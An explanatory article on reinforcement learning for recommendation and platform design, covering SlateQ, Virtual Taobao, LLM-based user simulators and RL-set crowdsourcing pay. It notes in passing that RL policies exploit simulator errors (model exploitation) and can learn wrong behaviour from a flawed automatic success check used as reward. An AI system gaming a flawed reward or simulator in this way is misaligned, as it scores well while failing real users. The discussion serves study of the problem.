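Suppose that a user in state s consumes item i, which earns a reward r and leads to state s′, where the system shows slate A′. SlateQ can then update its estimate with a version of SARSA, a standard RL method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action:

Q̄(s, i) ← (1 − α) Q̄(s, i) + α [ r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q̄(s′, j) ].

Each update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next slate. Suppose a clip had an estimated value of 8 minutes of viewing and a user has just watched it for 5. On the next slate, the user has a 30% chance of picking a video worth 10 minutes, a 50% chance of picking one worth 4, and a 20% chance of picking nothing, which is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 5 + 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 9.5 minutes. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 8 to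 8.15.

The update averages over everything the user might pick next, rather than using the item the user actually picks. This makes the estimates less noisy, but an error in the choice model then enters every update.

SARSA estimates the value of the policy already in use. If the system then switches to the slates with the highest estimated values, collects new data and repeats the process, the policy should keep improving. Q-learning instead estimates the value of the best policy directly. It replaces the slate that the system showed next with the best one it could have shown:

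Q̄(s, i) ← (1 − α) Q̄(s, i) + α [ r + γ max Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q̄(s′, j) ],

where the maximum is over all possible slates A′. Both methods converge to the right values in theory, provided that the two assumptions hold, the choice model is correct and users keep consuming every item often enough for the system to learn about it. Q-learning is more expensive to train, since every update requires a search for the best slate.

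### Finding the best list

Under the conditional logit, each item has a weight v(i) and the null option has a weight v₀. If picking nothing is worth 0, the value of a slate is

Σ v(i) Q̄(i) / (v₀ + Σ v(i)).

An obvious shortcut is to rank items by v(i) × Q̄(i) and take the first k, which is called top-k selection. Greedy selection is more careful. It fills one place at a time, always adding the item that gives the partly built slate the highest value. Ie and colleagues use a small example to show that both can fail:

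| Option | Weight | Value if consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0.8 |
| b₁ | 1 | 1 |
| b₂ | 1 | 1 |

On its own, a is worth 1.6/3 = 0.533 and either b item is worth 1/2 = 0.5, so greedy selection starts with a. It then adds one of the b items. The possible pairs are worth:

- a and b₁: (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.65
- b₁ and b₂: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.667

The best slate leaves out the most popular item, a. Replacing b₂ with item a makes the user less likely to pick nothing (1/4 instead of 1/3), but also less likely to pick one of the more valuable b items (1/4 instead of 2/3).

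Greedy selection loses only 2.5% here, but top-k selection can do far worse. Suppose the slate has one place and the null option has a weight of 0.01. A clickbait video has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.02, while a documentary has a weight of 0.01 and a value of 1. Top-k selection ranks items by weight times value, so it chooses the clickbait, which scores 0.02 to the documentary's 0.01. The slate then has a value of about 0.02. With the documentary, its value would have been 0.5, because half of users would have watched it.

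To find the best slate without trying them all, Ie and colleagues adapt a method that retailers use to decide which products to stock. Let x(i) be 1 if item i is on the slate and 0 if not. The slate's value is then a fraction with x in both the numerator and the denominator, which is awkward to maximise. The solution is to treat the inverse of the denominator as a variable of its own, t = 1/(v₀ + Σ x(i)v(i)), and to write y(i) for x(i) × t. The problem becomes:

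maximise Σ y(i) v(i) Q̄(i)

subject to v₀t + Σ y(i)v(i) = 1, Σ y(i) = kt, and 0 ≤ y(i) ≤ t for every item.

The variables now appear only in sums, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even with many items. (The paper's printed version omits the condition y(i) ≤ t, which stops one item from filling several places.) This program always has a best solution in which every y(i)/t is 0 or 1, although linear programs in general can have fractional answers, such as half an item. In the example, that solution is t = 1/3, with y = 1/3 for both b items and y = 0 for a, giving a value of 2/3.

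The weighted sum also holds for other choice models, but the way to search for the best slate changes. In the cascade model, the order of the items matters, and Ie and colleagues suggest top-k selection as a workable approximation.

### Tests in simulation and on YouTube

Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated users, who saw three of ten candidate documents at a time. Users could see a document's topic before choosing but not its quality, and they chose according to their interests, which shifted with what they read. Each user had limited time, and high-quality documents used up less of it, so a system could lengthen sessions by steering users towards topics with better documents.

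The table shows the average return per session, the simulation's measure of total engagement, across 5,000 simulated users. The short-sighted baseline accounted for only the immediate reward.

| Method | How it built slates | Average return | Gain over random slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 159.2 | – |
| Short-sighted | Top-k or greedy | 166.3 | 4.46% |
| SARSA | Top-k | 168.4 | 5.78% |
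| SARSA | Greedy | 172.1 | 8.10% |
| Q-learning | Linear program | 174.6 | 9.67% |

The best version of SlateQ had a 5% higher return than the short-sighted baseline. Much of the gain came from building better slates. Under top-k selection, planning ahead with SARSA added 2.1 points to the return. Switching from top-k to greedy selection added another 3.7, but the same switch did not improve the short-sighted system's return.

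A separate comparison tested the decomposition itself. An ordinary Q-learning system, which had to learn about each of 1,140 possible slates as a separate action, beat random slates by only 2.2%, while SlateQ with SARSA and top-k selection beat them by 6.3%. The ordinary system also took about six times as long to train.

In these simulations, the users followed the assumed choice model exactly, and the researchers designed the sessions so that planning would help. The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they give little evidence of how large the gain would be on a real platform. SlateQ also beat the baseline when simulated users chose by a different rule, though by a smaller margin.

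The live test on YouTube's home page lasted three weeks and covered a small fraction of users. The existing system ranked videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The new one used the same inputs and neural network design, but replaced that prediction with a SARSA estimate of engagement over the following days. Users who got the new recommendations had sessions with significantly more engagement time throughout the test. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

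The test measured engagement, so it provides no direct evidence that people were more satisfied or better off. It is also weak evidence for the choice model, because both systems built slates by top-k selection and differed mainly in whether they looked ahead. The live version was also cruder than the theory. In the published algorithm, the probability of picking a video from the next slate is its predicted click rate divided by the total for that slate. These probabilities add up to 1, so the algorithm ignores the chance that the user picks nothing and tends to overstate the value of a weak slate.

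### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that people choose only one item from a list is reasonable for YouTube, where they watch one video at a time. If a person returns to the page and picks a second video, the system records a new choice in a new state. The assumption suits a shop less well if people open several product pages from one list, or a news site if readers open five articles in separate tabs.

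In *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reports that 98.3% of slates on one of its shopping services received at most one click and 99.99% led to at most one purchase. The click figure includes slates that nobody clicked on, so multiple clicks were more common among the slates that received any. If only 10% of slates received clicks, for example, 17% of those would have received more than one.

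Deffayet and colleagues used simulated users who could click on several items to compare SlateQ with their own method, GeMS, which has no explicit choice model. GeMS trains a neural network on past slates and clicks to compress each slate into a short list of numbers, and the RL system then chooses those numbers instead of items. GeMS averaged between 243 and 305 clicks over 100 slates of ten items, depending on the version of the simulator. SlateQ averaged between 118 and 210, even though the researchers gave it the simulator's true click model. SlateQ did worst in versions where users lost interest in slates with more than four items on the same topic.

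The single-choice assumption is only part of the reason for this gap. The researchers used SlateQ's fast top-k version, which they say may also have contributed, and GeMS had first learned from 100,000 logged sessions. Even though its assumption was false here, SlateQ did much better than a short-sighted system with perfect knowledge of users' tastes, which received between 79 and 108 clicks.

The assumption that outcomes depend only on the selected item fails when people react to items they don't choose. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that these items can make people curious. Unchosen items can also bore people. For example, a viewer who has scrolled past ten thumbnails about a celebrity trial may be tired of the subject.

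*CIRS* (2022) studied 7,176 users of a video platform and found that people watched a smaller share of a video, and spent less time in its comments, when the platform had recently recommended many similar ones. SlateQ would miss this effect to the extent that people had skipped those earlier videos. ByteDance's engineers track how often a user sees a category without clicking on anything in it, a related measure they call fatigue.

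Under the same assumption, the items people pass over don't affect how much they enjoy what they pick. In practice, a shopper who buys a jacket may be less happy with it after noticing a better one on the same page. Ie and colleagues consider such effects small enough to ignore in many recommenders, and suggest future research on models in which unconsumed items influence the user.

### What later systems keep and what they drop

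Later researchers have removed different parts of SlateQ. Giovanidis's SlateFree keeps a value for each item but drops the choice model. An item's value is the average value of the slates that contain it, and the system recommends the items with the highest averages. In the three-item example, if the system shows every pair equally often, a averages 0.65 and each b item averages 0.658, so SlateFree finds the right slate without choice probabilities. But these averages depend on which items the system usually shows together. If that changes, the system has to learn the values again, whereas SlateQ can immediately calculate the value of a new combination.

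The generative recommenders that large platforms adopted in 2025 and 2026 write a list much as a language model writes a sentence, with each item depending on the ones before it. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec*, generate the list for a whole session and use a separate neural network, the reward model, to judge which of several lists is better. They then train the generator on these judgements with direct preference optimisation (DPO). At Tencent, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *HiGR*, train their system in a similar way, using pairs of better and worse lists that they construct from users' behaviour. In live tests, their system increased watch time by 1.22%.

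These systems still use the logit formula, but not to model which item a user picks. DPO derives from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the formula to give the probability that one list is preferred to another. Many generators also use the formula to choose the next item for a list, where it describes the system's behaviour rather than the user's.

One reason to judge whole lists is that an item's appeal can depend on its neighbours. *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks* (2023) describes a user study that kept an item in fourth place on a page of 20 and changed only the items around it. People clicked on the item more often when it stood out. A conditional logit with fixed weights can explain this only if the neighbours had become less attractive. Online shops have for some years used models that score whole lists. *Generator and Critic* (2020) reports that one such system raised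 the number of orders at a large shopping site by 5%.

*OneTrans-GSR* makes a more direct comparison, between a reward model that ByteDance's engineers built to score the whole slate and a simple sum of item predictions. Swapping the first and last items on a slate changed the whole-slate model's score for expected sales about 15 times as much as it changed the sum's. Nobody had seen the rearranged slates, so there is no way to tell whether the larger change was right. On slates that users had seen, the two were almost equally good at ranking a slate that got clicks above one that didn't. The whole-slate model was correct 81.6% of the time and the sum 81.5%. But the sum overestimated the total number of clicks by 9%, while the whole-slate model got it right.

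The live tests do not show whether dropping the choice model helps. ByteDance's complete system increased sales per user by 2.63% over an older system in a week-long test, but the older system also scored whole slates. Tencent's test did not compare HiGR with SlateQ either.

Other researchers have kept the explicit choice model and made it more realistic or easier to learn. Chen, Dai and Lvu (2026), in *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits*, add the position of each product to the conditional logit. In the simpler version, each position multiplies the weight of any product placed there by a fixed factor. In the general version, each product has a separate weight in each position, so some products can benefit more than others from being at the top of the page. They prove that their algorithm for the simpler version learns about as fast as any algorithm could. However, the algorithm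 maximises immediate results and has no user state to plan over. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) gives a fast way to learn weights that predict choices from every possible slate.

SlateQ's weighted sum also survives inside *OneTrans-GSR*. ByteDance wanted its system to favour items that lead customers to buy again within 14 days. Such purchases are too rare and too delayed to train a model that scores whole slates, so the engineers went back to single items and cited SlateQ for the method. They score a slate as

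Σ P(click) × P(purchase after a click) × P(repeat purchase after a purchase),

where the sum runs over its items. This has the same form as SlateQ's result, with a neural network's click prediction in place of the conditional logit and a single later event in place of all future rewards. Repeat purchases rose by 2.03% in the live test, though the test changed the whole system at once and cannot show how much of the rise came from this score.

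## Can a system be trained on simulated customers?

An RL algorithm may need millions of trials, far more than a shop can run on its customers. A user simulator, a program that imitates the users, runs each trial at almost no cost. The policy can make its early mistakes in the simulator, and the shop uses only the trained version with real customers.

Engineers already train systems on simulated machines. At Google's data centres, they trained a neural network to model the cooling system, then trained a policy on that network. Customers are harder to simulate than cooling systems. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender.

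Researchers on two projects have trained a policy on simulated users and then shown that it did better with real people. One project was a search engine at the Chinese online shop Taobao, and the other was a writing assistant. Both simulators learned from records of human behaviour. In both projects, the researchers also trained a policy that did well with simulated users but not with real ones.

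### Virtual Taobao

When a Taobao customer types a search, the search engine sorts the matching products and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) describe this exchange from both sides. Some of the researchers worked for Taobao's owner, Alibaba.

The engine and the customer are each other's environment. For the engine, the state is the customer's features and request. The action is a vector, a list of numbers that determines how the engine sorts the products, and the reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. For the customer, the state also includes the engine's action and the page number, and the possible actions are to buy, turn the page or leave.

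This choice model is coarser than a conditional logit. A simulated customer responds to the engine's vector rather than to products, so the model gives the probability that a customer will buy something from a page but not which item they will pick.

To build the simulator, Shi and colleagues first needed to generate customers with a realistic mix of features and requests. They started with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into made-up customers, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. Training alternates between the two until the made-up customers are hard to distinguish from real ones.

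The standard GAN mostly produced the commonest kinds of customer. A policy that trained on them would have learned little about everybody else. Shi and colleagues' version, GAN-SD (GAN for simulating distributions), adds two terms, so that the generator maximises

d + α H(p) − β KL(p ‖ q).

Here d is the discriminator's score for the made-up customers, p is the generator's mix of customer types, and q is the real mix. The entropy H(p) is highest when all types are equally common, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the generator's mix is from the real one. Shi and colleagues set α and β to 1.

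Suppose three types of customer make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the real population. The two added terms total 0.07 if the generator produces these types in the proportions 90%, 10% and 0%, and 0.90 if it matches the real mix. But their total is highest, at 0.99, for a mix of about 47%, 33% and 19%. On their own, these terms would therefore lead the generator to produce too many rare customers, and the discriminator has to correct for this. When Shi and colleagues generated a million customers, the proportions by search category and purchasing power were similar to the real ones.

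### Learning how customers respond

The simulator also has to predict what each customer does. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict each recorded action from the state in which it occurred. However, Taobao's records were collected while the platform followed one particular policy, and customers may behave differently under another.

Suppose the old engine puts its best matches on page one. Customers who reach page three have already turned down the best products, so few of them buy. If a new engine saves some good matches for page three, different customers will get there, and a model trained on the old records will underestimate their purchases. The records may also contain hardly any pages like the ones the new engine shows. Over time, customers may also start turning more pages, because the later ones are more worth seeing.

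Shi and colleagues' response is multi-agent adversarial imitation learning (MAIL), which learns an imitation of the platform together with an imitation of the customer. Each round has five steps:

1. GAN-SD generates a customer with a search request.
2. The imitation engine chooses an action.
3. The simulated customer buys, turns the page or leaves, and the visit continues until it ends.
4. A discriminator learns to distinguish simulated visits from recorded ones.
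5. An RL algorithm adjusts the imitation engine and the simulated customer together, and rewards them for visits that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.

Nobody knows what reward real customers are pursuing, so Shi and colleagues reward the simulated customer for resembling real behaviour. The simulator can therefore reproduce purchases without estimating what customers want. After training, they keep the simulated customer and replace the imitation engine with the policy they want to train. They expect that training the customer and the imitation engine together will keep the customer's behaviour realistic under different engines.

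To test this, Shi and colleagues built two simulators from a single day's records, one with MAIL and one with behaviour cloning, and trained a policy in each. They then tried both policies in simulators built from records made a day, a week and a month later. The policy from the behaviour-cloning simulator lost its advantage over a random policy faster, and did worse than random after a month. This test favours MAIL, however, because they also used MAIL to build the later simulators.

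No imitation method can learn how customers would react to pages they never saw. To get varied data, Taobao ran a random search policy on part of its real traffic and collected about 400 million records. Training inside the simulator didn't affect customers, but building it required random trials on real people. Shi and colleagues say that their method works with records from any policy, but they didn't test it on records from an ordinary search engine, which would cover far fewer possibilities.

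### Overfitting the simulator

The simulator was most accurate for policies similar to the one that produced the records, but such policies offer little improvement over it. TRPO, the powerful RL algorithm that Shi and colleagues used, could easily find a policy that did well in the simulator and poorly in the real shop. This is an example of model exploitation, in which a policy scores well because of errors in the user model.

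An obvious remedy is to penalise policies for being too different from the old one. In practice, Shi and colleagues say, the old policy is not available for comparison. But most of the recorded actions were short vectors, so they penalised long ones. Their action norm constraint replaces the reward r with

r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)),

where ‖a‖ is the length (norm) of the engine's action, μ is a threshold that most recorded actions stay below, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. A purchase after an action of length 0.01 or less earns the full reward of 1, while a purchase after an action of length 0.51 earns 1/1.5 = 0.67. The longer action is therefore worthwhile only if it makes a purchase at least 1.5 times as likely.

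In a live test at Taobao, the policy with the constraint consistently led to higher sales than the policy without it, in both the number and the value of goods. Shi and colleagues show the size of this advantage only in a chart. The length of a vector is only a rough guide to how familiar an action is. For example, reversing the sign of every ranking weight in a vector reverses the order of the products but doesn't change the vector's length.

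Shi and colleagues compared their policy with two that learned from the same records without a simulator. One imitated the actions that had come before purchases, and the other also avoided actions that had not led to purchases.

| Policy | Pages that led to a purchase |
|---|---|
| Imitates successful actions | 9.6% |
| Also avoids unsuccessful actions | 9.8% |
| Trained in Virtual Taobao | 10.1% |

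Revenue was more than 2% higher with the policy trained in the simulator, even though the simulator contained no prices and the policy had trained only to produce purchases. Because real customers spent the money, this is much stronger evidence than a score in a simulation. But Shi and colleagues give no margins of error, and they compared the policy with two simple methods rather than Taobao's usual search engine. The result shows that a policy trained on simulated customers can work with real ones, but not that building a simulator is the best use of 400 million records.

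### Simulators written by hand

In RecSim, a simulation platform from Google, designers write the simulated users themselves. They specify what kinds of users and items exist, how a user chooses from a slate, and how each choice changes the user's interests. The choice rule can be a standard formula such as the conditional logit. Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on simulated readers of this type.

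A designer who writes the rules knows what is true in the simulation and can check whether an algorithm finds it. RecSim also represents individual items, which Virtual Taobao does not. But *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that RecSim's user and item models are too simple, and that realistic starting distributions are hard to choose without enough data.

A policy trained on simulated users can only learn about behavior that the designer programmed into them. *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a rule that makes simulated users slowly become addicted to certain categories of film. A policy might earn high rewards by encouraging the addiction, but this would not be evidence that real viewers become addicted.

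Hand-written users are better for testing what an algorithm would do under particular conditions. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* recommends them for probing extreme cases, which can be informative even when they aren't typical. For example, a designer could check what a recommender shows someone who clicks on every angry headline.

### Simulated sellers

Sellers, like customers, react to a platform's policy, changing their prices according to how many buyers it sends them. In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce*, Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2018) use RL to decide how to divide buyers' attention among sellers. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with setting rules under which self-interested people produce the result the designer wants.

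In their model, all sellers offer the same item. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a buyer who sees price p buys with probability 1 − p. Each showing brings in an expected revenue of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. But a seller whose cost is c wants to maximise profit, (p − c)(1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + c)/2. With a cost of 0.4, the seller's best price is 0.7, which brings in 0.21 per showing, compared with the maximum of 0.25. The platform can raise revenue by showing sellers with lower prices more often. It can also influence prices, since sellers who get more buyers after a price cut learn that lower prices increase their profit.

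Real sellers don't know these formulas, so Cai and colleagues assume that sellers experiment, following one of four learning rules. Under the simplest, a seller usually charges the price that has worked best so far and tries a random price about 10% of the time. Under another, the seller tries random prices for 20 rounds and then sticks with the best. Under the other two, the seller adjusts more gradually to what each price has earned.

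With 200 sellers, the RL policy earned more revenue than two common rules of thumb and a standard deep RL algorithm. It did so for each of the four learning rules and for a mixture of them. The sellers were all simulated, so the experiments do not show how the policy would work in a real market.

In *Speeding up the Metabolism in E-commerce by Reinforcement Mechanism Design*, Alibaba researchers He, Pan and colleagues (2018) object that the approach needs an accurate model of seller behaviour, which they consider unattainable. They model products instead, and assume that each one goes through introduction, growth, maturity and decline. In their model, a product reaches maturity only if enough people see it in time, so showing a promising new product early can have benefits later. But this is another assumption about how a market responds, and they too tested their policy in a simulated shop.

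### Language models as shoppers

With a large language model, designers can build a simulator without writing behavioural rules or collecting millions of records. A designer describes a person and a goal, and the model writes what that person says or does next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes such simulators as text world models, which predict in words how a situation changes after an action. The choice model is implicit in the language model, and a designer can examine it only by running the language model.

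A direct test is to give the model part of a real shopping session and ask it to predict the shopper's next action. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) did this with 31,865 sessions containing 230,965 actions. With instructions alone, versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Claude got 11.86% of actions right. Further training (fine-tuning) on real sessions greatly improved the results.

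These tests are strict. *Customer-R1* (2025), for example, counts a prediction as correct only if every part matches. If the shopper typed something into a box, the model has to predict the right box and the exact text. Even a perfect choice model would fail such a test much of the time. If a shopper is equally likely to click on any of three products, a model that gives each product the correct probability will name the right one only a third of the time.

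A simulator used to train a policy needs realistic probabilities more than correct guesses, so the 11.86% figure does not measure how far the models were from being good simulators. The improvement from fine-tuning is more informative because it shows that shoppers' behaviour contained patterns the models missed when given only instructions.

*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to train the simulated shopper itself. It rewards a language model separately for choosing the right type of action and for filling in the details, so the model gets some credit if it correctly predicts a click but not which button. It also rewards the model for being confident in its stated reason for the action, although the model can be confident in a reason that isn't the shopper's real one.

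The available data limits how much such models can learn about individuals. OPeRA, a public dataset that combines shoppers' actions with their descriptions of themselves and their reasons, contains 692 sessions from only 51 people, according to *See, Think, Act* (2025).

### How simulated users differ from people

Conversations test a simulator more fully than clicks do. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents. One task was to return a faulty air purifier. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 language-model simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

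They combined six comparisons into one index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The first four scores cover communication style, how users give information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to problems. ECE measures the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, and Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

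Each behavioural score is an average over several measures. For a measure with value M in the simulator and H in people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48 out of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with one another, the result was 92.7. The average hides a large difference in style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. GPT-4o shows what this difference looks like in practice:

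| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the person gave a name and postcode only when asked and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. When an agent made mistakes, people complained or repeated themselves, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else.

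Such cooperation makes the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. An agent trained on these simulators would get little practice with customers who are impatient or leave things out.

τ-bench uses an automatic check to decide whether a conversation succeeded, but of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Many RL systems use this kind of check as their reward, so even an agent trained on perfectly realistic customers could learn the wrong behavior.

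### Does a more capable model make a better simulator?

Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general capability and its score as a simulator. OpenAI's models tended to improve, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. A likely reason is that companies train models to be helpful and clear, which real customers often are not.

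All 31 simulators are older than the best models of late 2026. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customers. The agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations, which suggests that newer models are no harder to please. The size of the gap between simulated customers and people is uncertain, however, because they used GPT-5.5 as the agent but give the same 63.6% success rate with people that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers.

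Zhou and colleagues tried to improve GPT-5-mini's simulation of customers by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness became more like that of people, but it expressed uncertainty too often and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They describe this as a small initial experiment, so other instructions might work better.

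The study's human data also has limits. The participants were Americans playing assigned roles, and someone paid to pretend that a purifier is broken may be more patient than a customer whose own purifier has broken. Zhou and colleagues measured behaviour mostly by matching words and phrases, which can misclassify ordinary remarks as reactions to an error.

### Customers who decide not to buy

Assigned roles leave out the customer's decision whether to buy anything, which matters a great deal in a shop. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined this decision using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

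At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the transcript so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored higher than the real ones by 0.09 points for people who eventually paid and by 0.40 points for people who did not. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones expressed resistance.

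Part of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. People who end up not buying are more likely to have sent a next message that was less keen than the conversation had suggested, and a simulator given only the conversation so far cannot predict this. Its messages would seem too keen for non-buyers and not keen enough for buyers, and the two errors would cancel out overall. Chen's simulator produced messages that were too keen for both groups, so it was biased.

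Chen then added to the prompt that the simulated customer could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The overall bias fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, and Chen concludes that better prompts cannot solve the problem. A more hopeful interpretation is also possible, because even an unbiased simulator would leave the same kind of difference if it had no information about future outcomes.

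The original bias would still mislead a system trained on the simulated customers. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent rewarded for interest would learn to pitch more often than real customers' interest justifies. In choice-model terms, the simulator gives the null option too low a probability.

### Training on simulated users and testing on people

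The differences above matter for training only if they lead to a worse policy. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) by training copies of the same small language model to be helpful assistants, varying only the simulated user.

One simulator was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant could not see. After up to five exchanges, two other language models scored how well the assistant had met the goal, and this score was the reward.

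Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing, such as a blog post or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants and chose the one they preferred. The table compares their choices with the assistants' average scores with simulated users.

| Tested with | Before training | Trained on role-playing simulator | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
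|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator (score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator (score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People (wins against the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training on the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. They preferred the other assistant to the untrained one, and chose it over the one trained on the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator would have given some warning of this, since the assistant trained on the role-playing simulator scored almost 10 points lower than the other when both talked to the fine-tuned simulator.

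Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-playing simulator's predictable replies, which let the assistant practice only a narrow range of conversations. Shi and colleagues had a related problem when their first GAN produced mostly common types of customers.

Suh and colleagues tried making the role-playing simulator more varied by starting with real opening messages and adding personalities such as an impatient user. On WildBench, a test based on real requests to chatbots, these changes raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained version from 55.4% to as much as 61.3%. The fine-tuned simulator produced a win rate of 68.4%. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator raised this to 75.0%, while a larger role-playing simulator brought no significant gain. WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuning data, which may have helped the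 fine-tuned simulator there, but this concern does not apply to the choices of the 283 participants.

This is the most direct evidence that a simulator's realism affects how well the resulting policy works with people. But it concerns small assistants and writing tasks, in which people say what they want and do not have to spend money.

Phan and colleagues applied the same approach to agents that carry out tasks. They trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's own explanations of their messages. They also taught it 13 awkward habits, such as changing requirements halfway through. Agents that trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. No people took part in that test, so it is weaker evidence for the approach than the preferences of Suh and colleagues' participants.

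### Using simulators to compare designs

A simulator can also help a company compare finished systems, which may require less realism. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model simulating people searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8, and its searches almost never found the same passages as theirs. Yet when the same model judged how relevant the search results were, the resulting ranking of search systems closely matched the official one, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. The ranking used only these relevance judgments, so the model did not need to imitate users well.

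Shops need to predict whether a new page will lead people to buy more, and that prediction does depend on imitating them. *SimGym* compares its simulated shoppers with real customers in 50 shops that had changed their pages. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers visit both versions of the page, and *SimGym* checks whether the share who put something in the cart moves in the same direction as it did among real customers. With only 50 shops, the margin of error on the percentage of correct predictions can be as large as 14 percentage points either way.

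Even a simulator that predicts such changes well may not be safe to train on. A designer comparing two pages tests only two cases, both of which a person considered sensible. An RL algorithm tries thousands of policies and keeps the one with the highest score, so it is much more likely to find cases where the simulator is wrong.

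## How do crowdsourcing systems learn what to pay workers?

A company that pays people to label data cannot see how carefully they work, and it usually does not know the right answers, which is why it needs the labels. If the company pays the same amount for every label, a worker who wants to earn as much as possible per hour has a reason to guess.

A crowdsourcing company can check workers' accuracy with golden questions, whose answers it already knows, but these cost money and produce no new labels. Peer prediction instead pays workers according to how their answers compare with those of another worker, chosen at random. Designers of such schemes often need to know in advance how accurate workers are and the cost to them of making an effort, and they often assume that workers are fully rational. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu,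 Liu and colleagues, 2018) instead uses RL to learn how workers respond to different levels of pay.

### Paying for labels without knowing the answers

In each round, the system gives a batch of yes-or-no tasks to at least three workers. Each worker decides how often to make an effort and how often to report honestly. Effort has a cost c and leads to the right answer with probability P_H. Without effort, the worker guesses, which costs nothing and is right half the time. If a worker makes an effort on a share e of tasks and reports honestly on a share h, the probability that a label is correct is

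0.5 + e(2h − 1)(P_H − 0.5).

If P_H = 0.9, an honest worker who makes an effort on every task is right 90% of the time, and one who makes an effort on half of the tasks is right 70% of the time. A worker who works out every answer and reports the opposite is right 10% of the time.

The pay for each label is

a(score − 0.5) + b,

where b is a fixed base payment and the score is the estimated probability that the label is correct. The RL system chooses only the scale a, which sets how strongly pay depends on quality.

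To calculate the scores, Hu and colleagues use a method called Gibbs sampling:

1. Start with a random guess at the right answer to every task.
2. For one task, calculate how likely "yes" and "no" are, given the workers' labels and the current guesses for all the other tasks. Workers whose labels match those other guesses have more influence.
3. Draw a new guess for this task with these probabilities, and move on to the next task.
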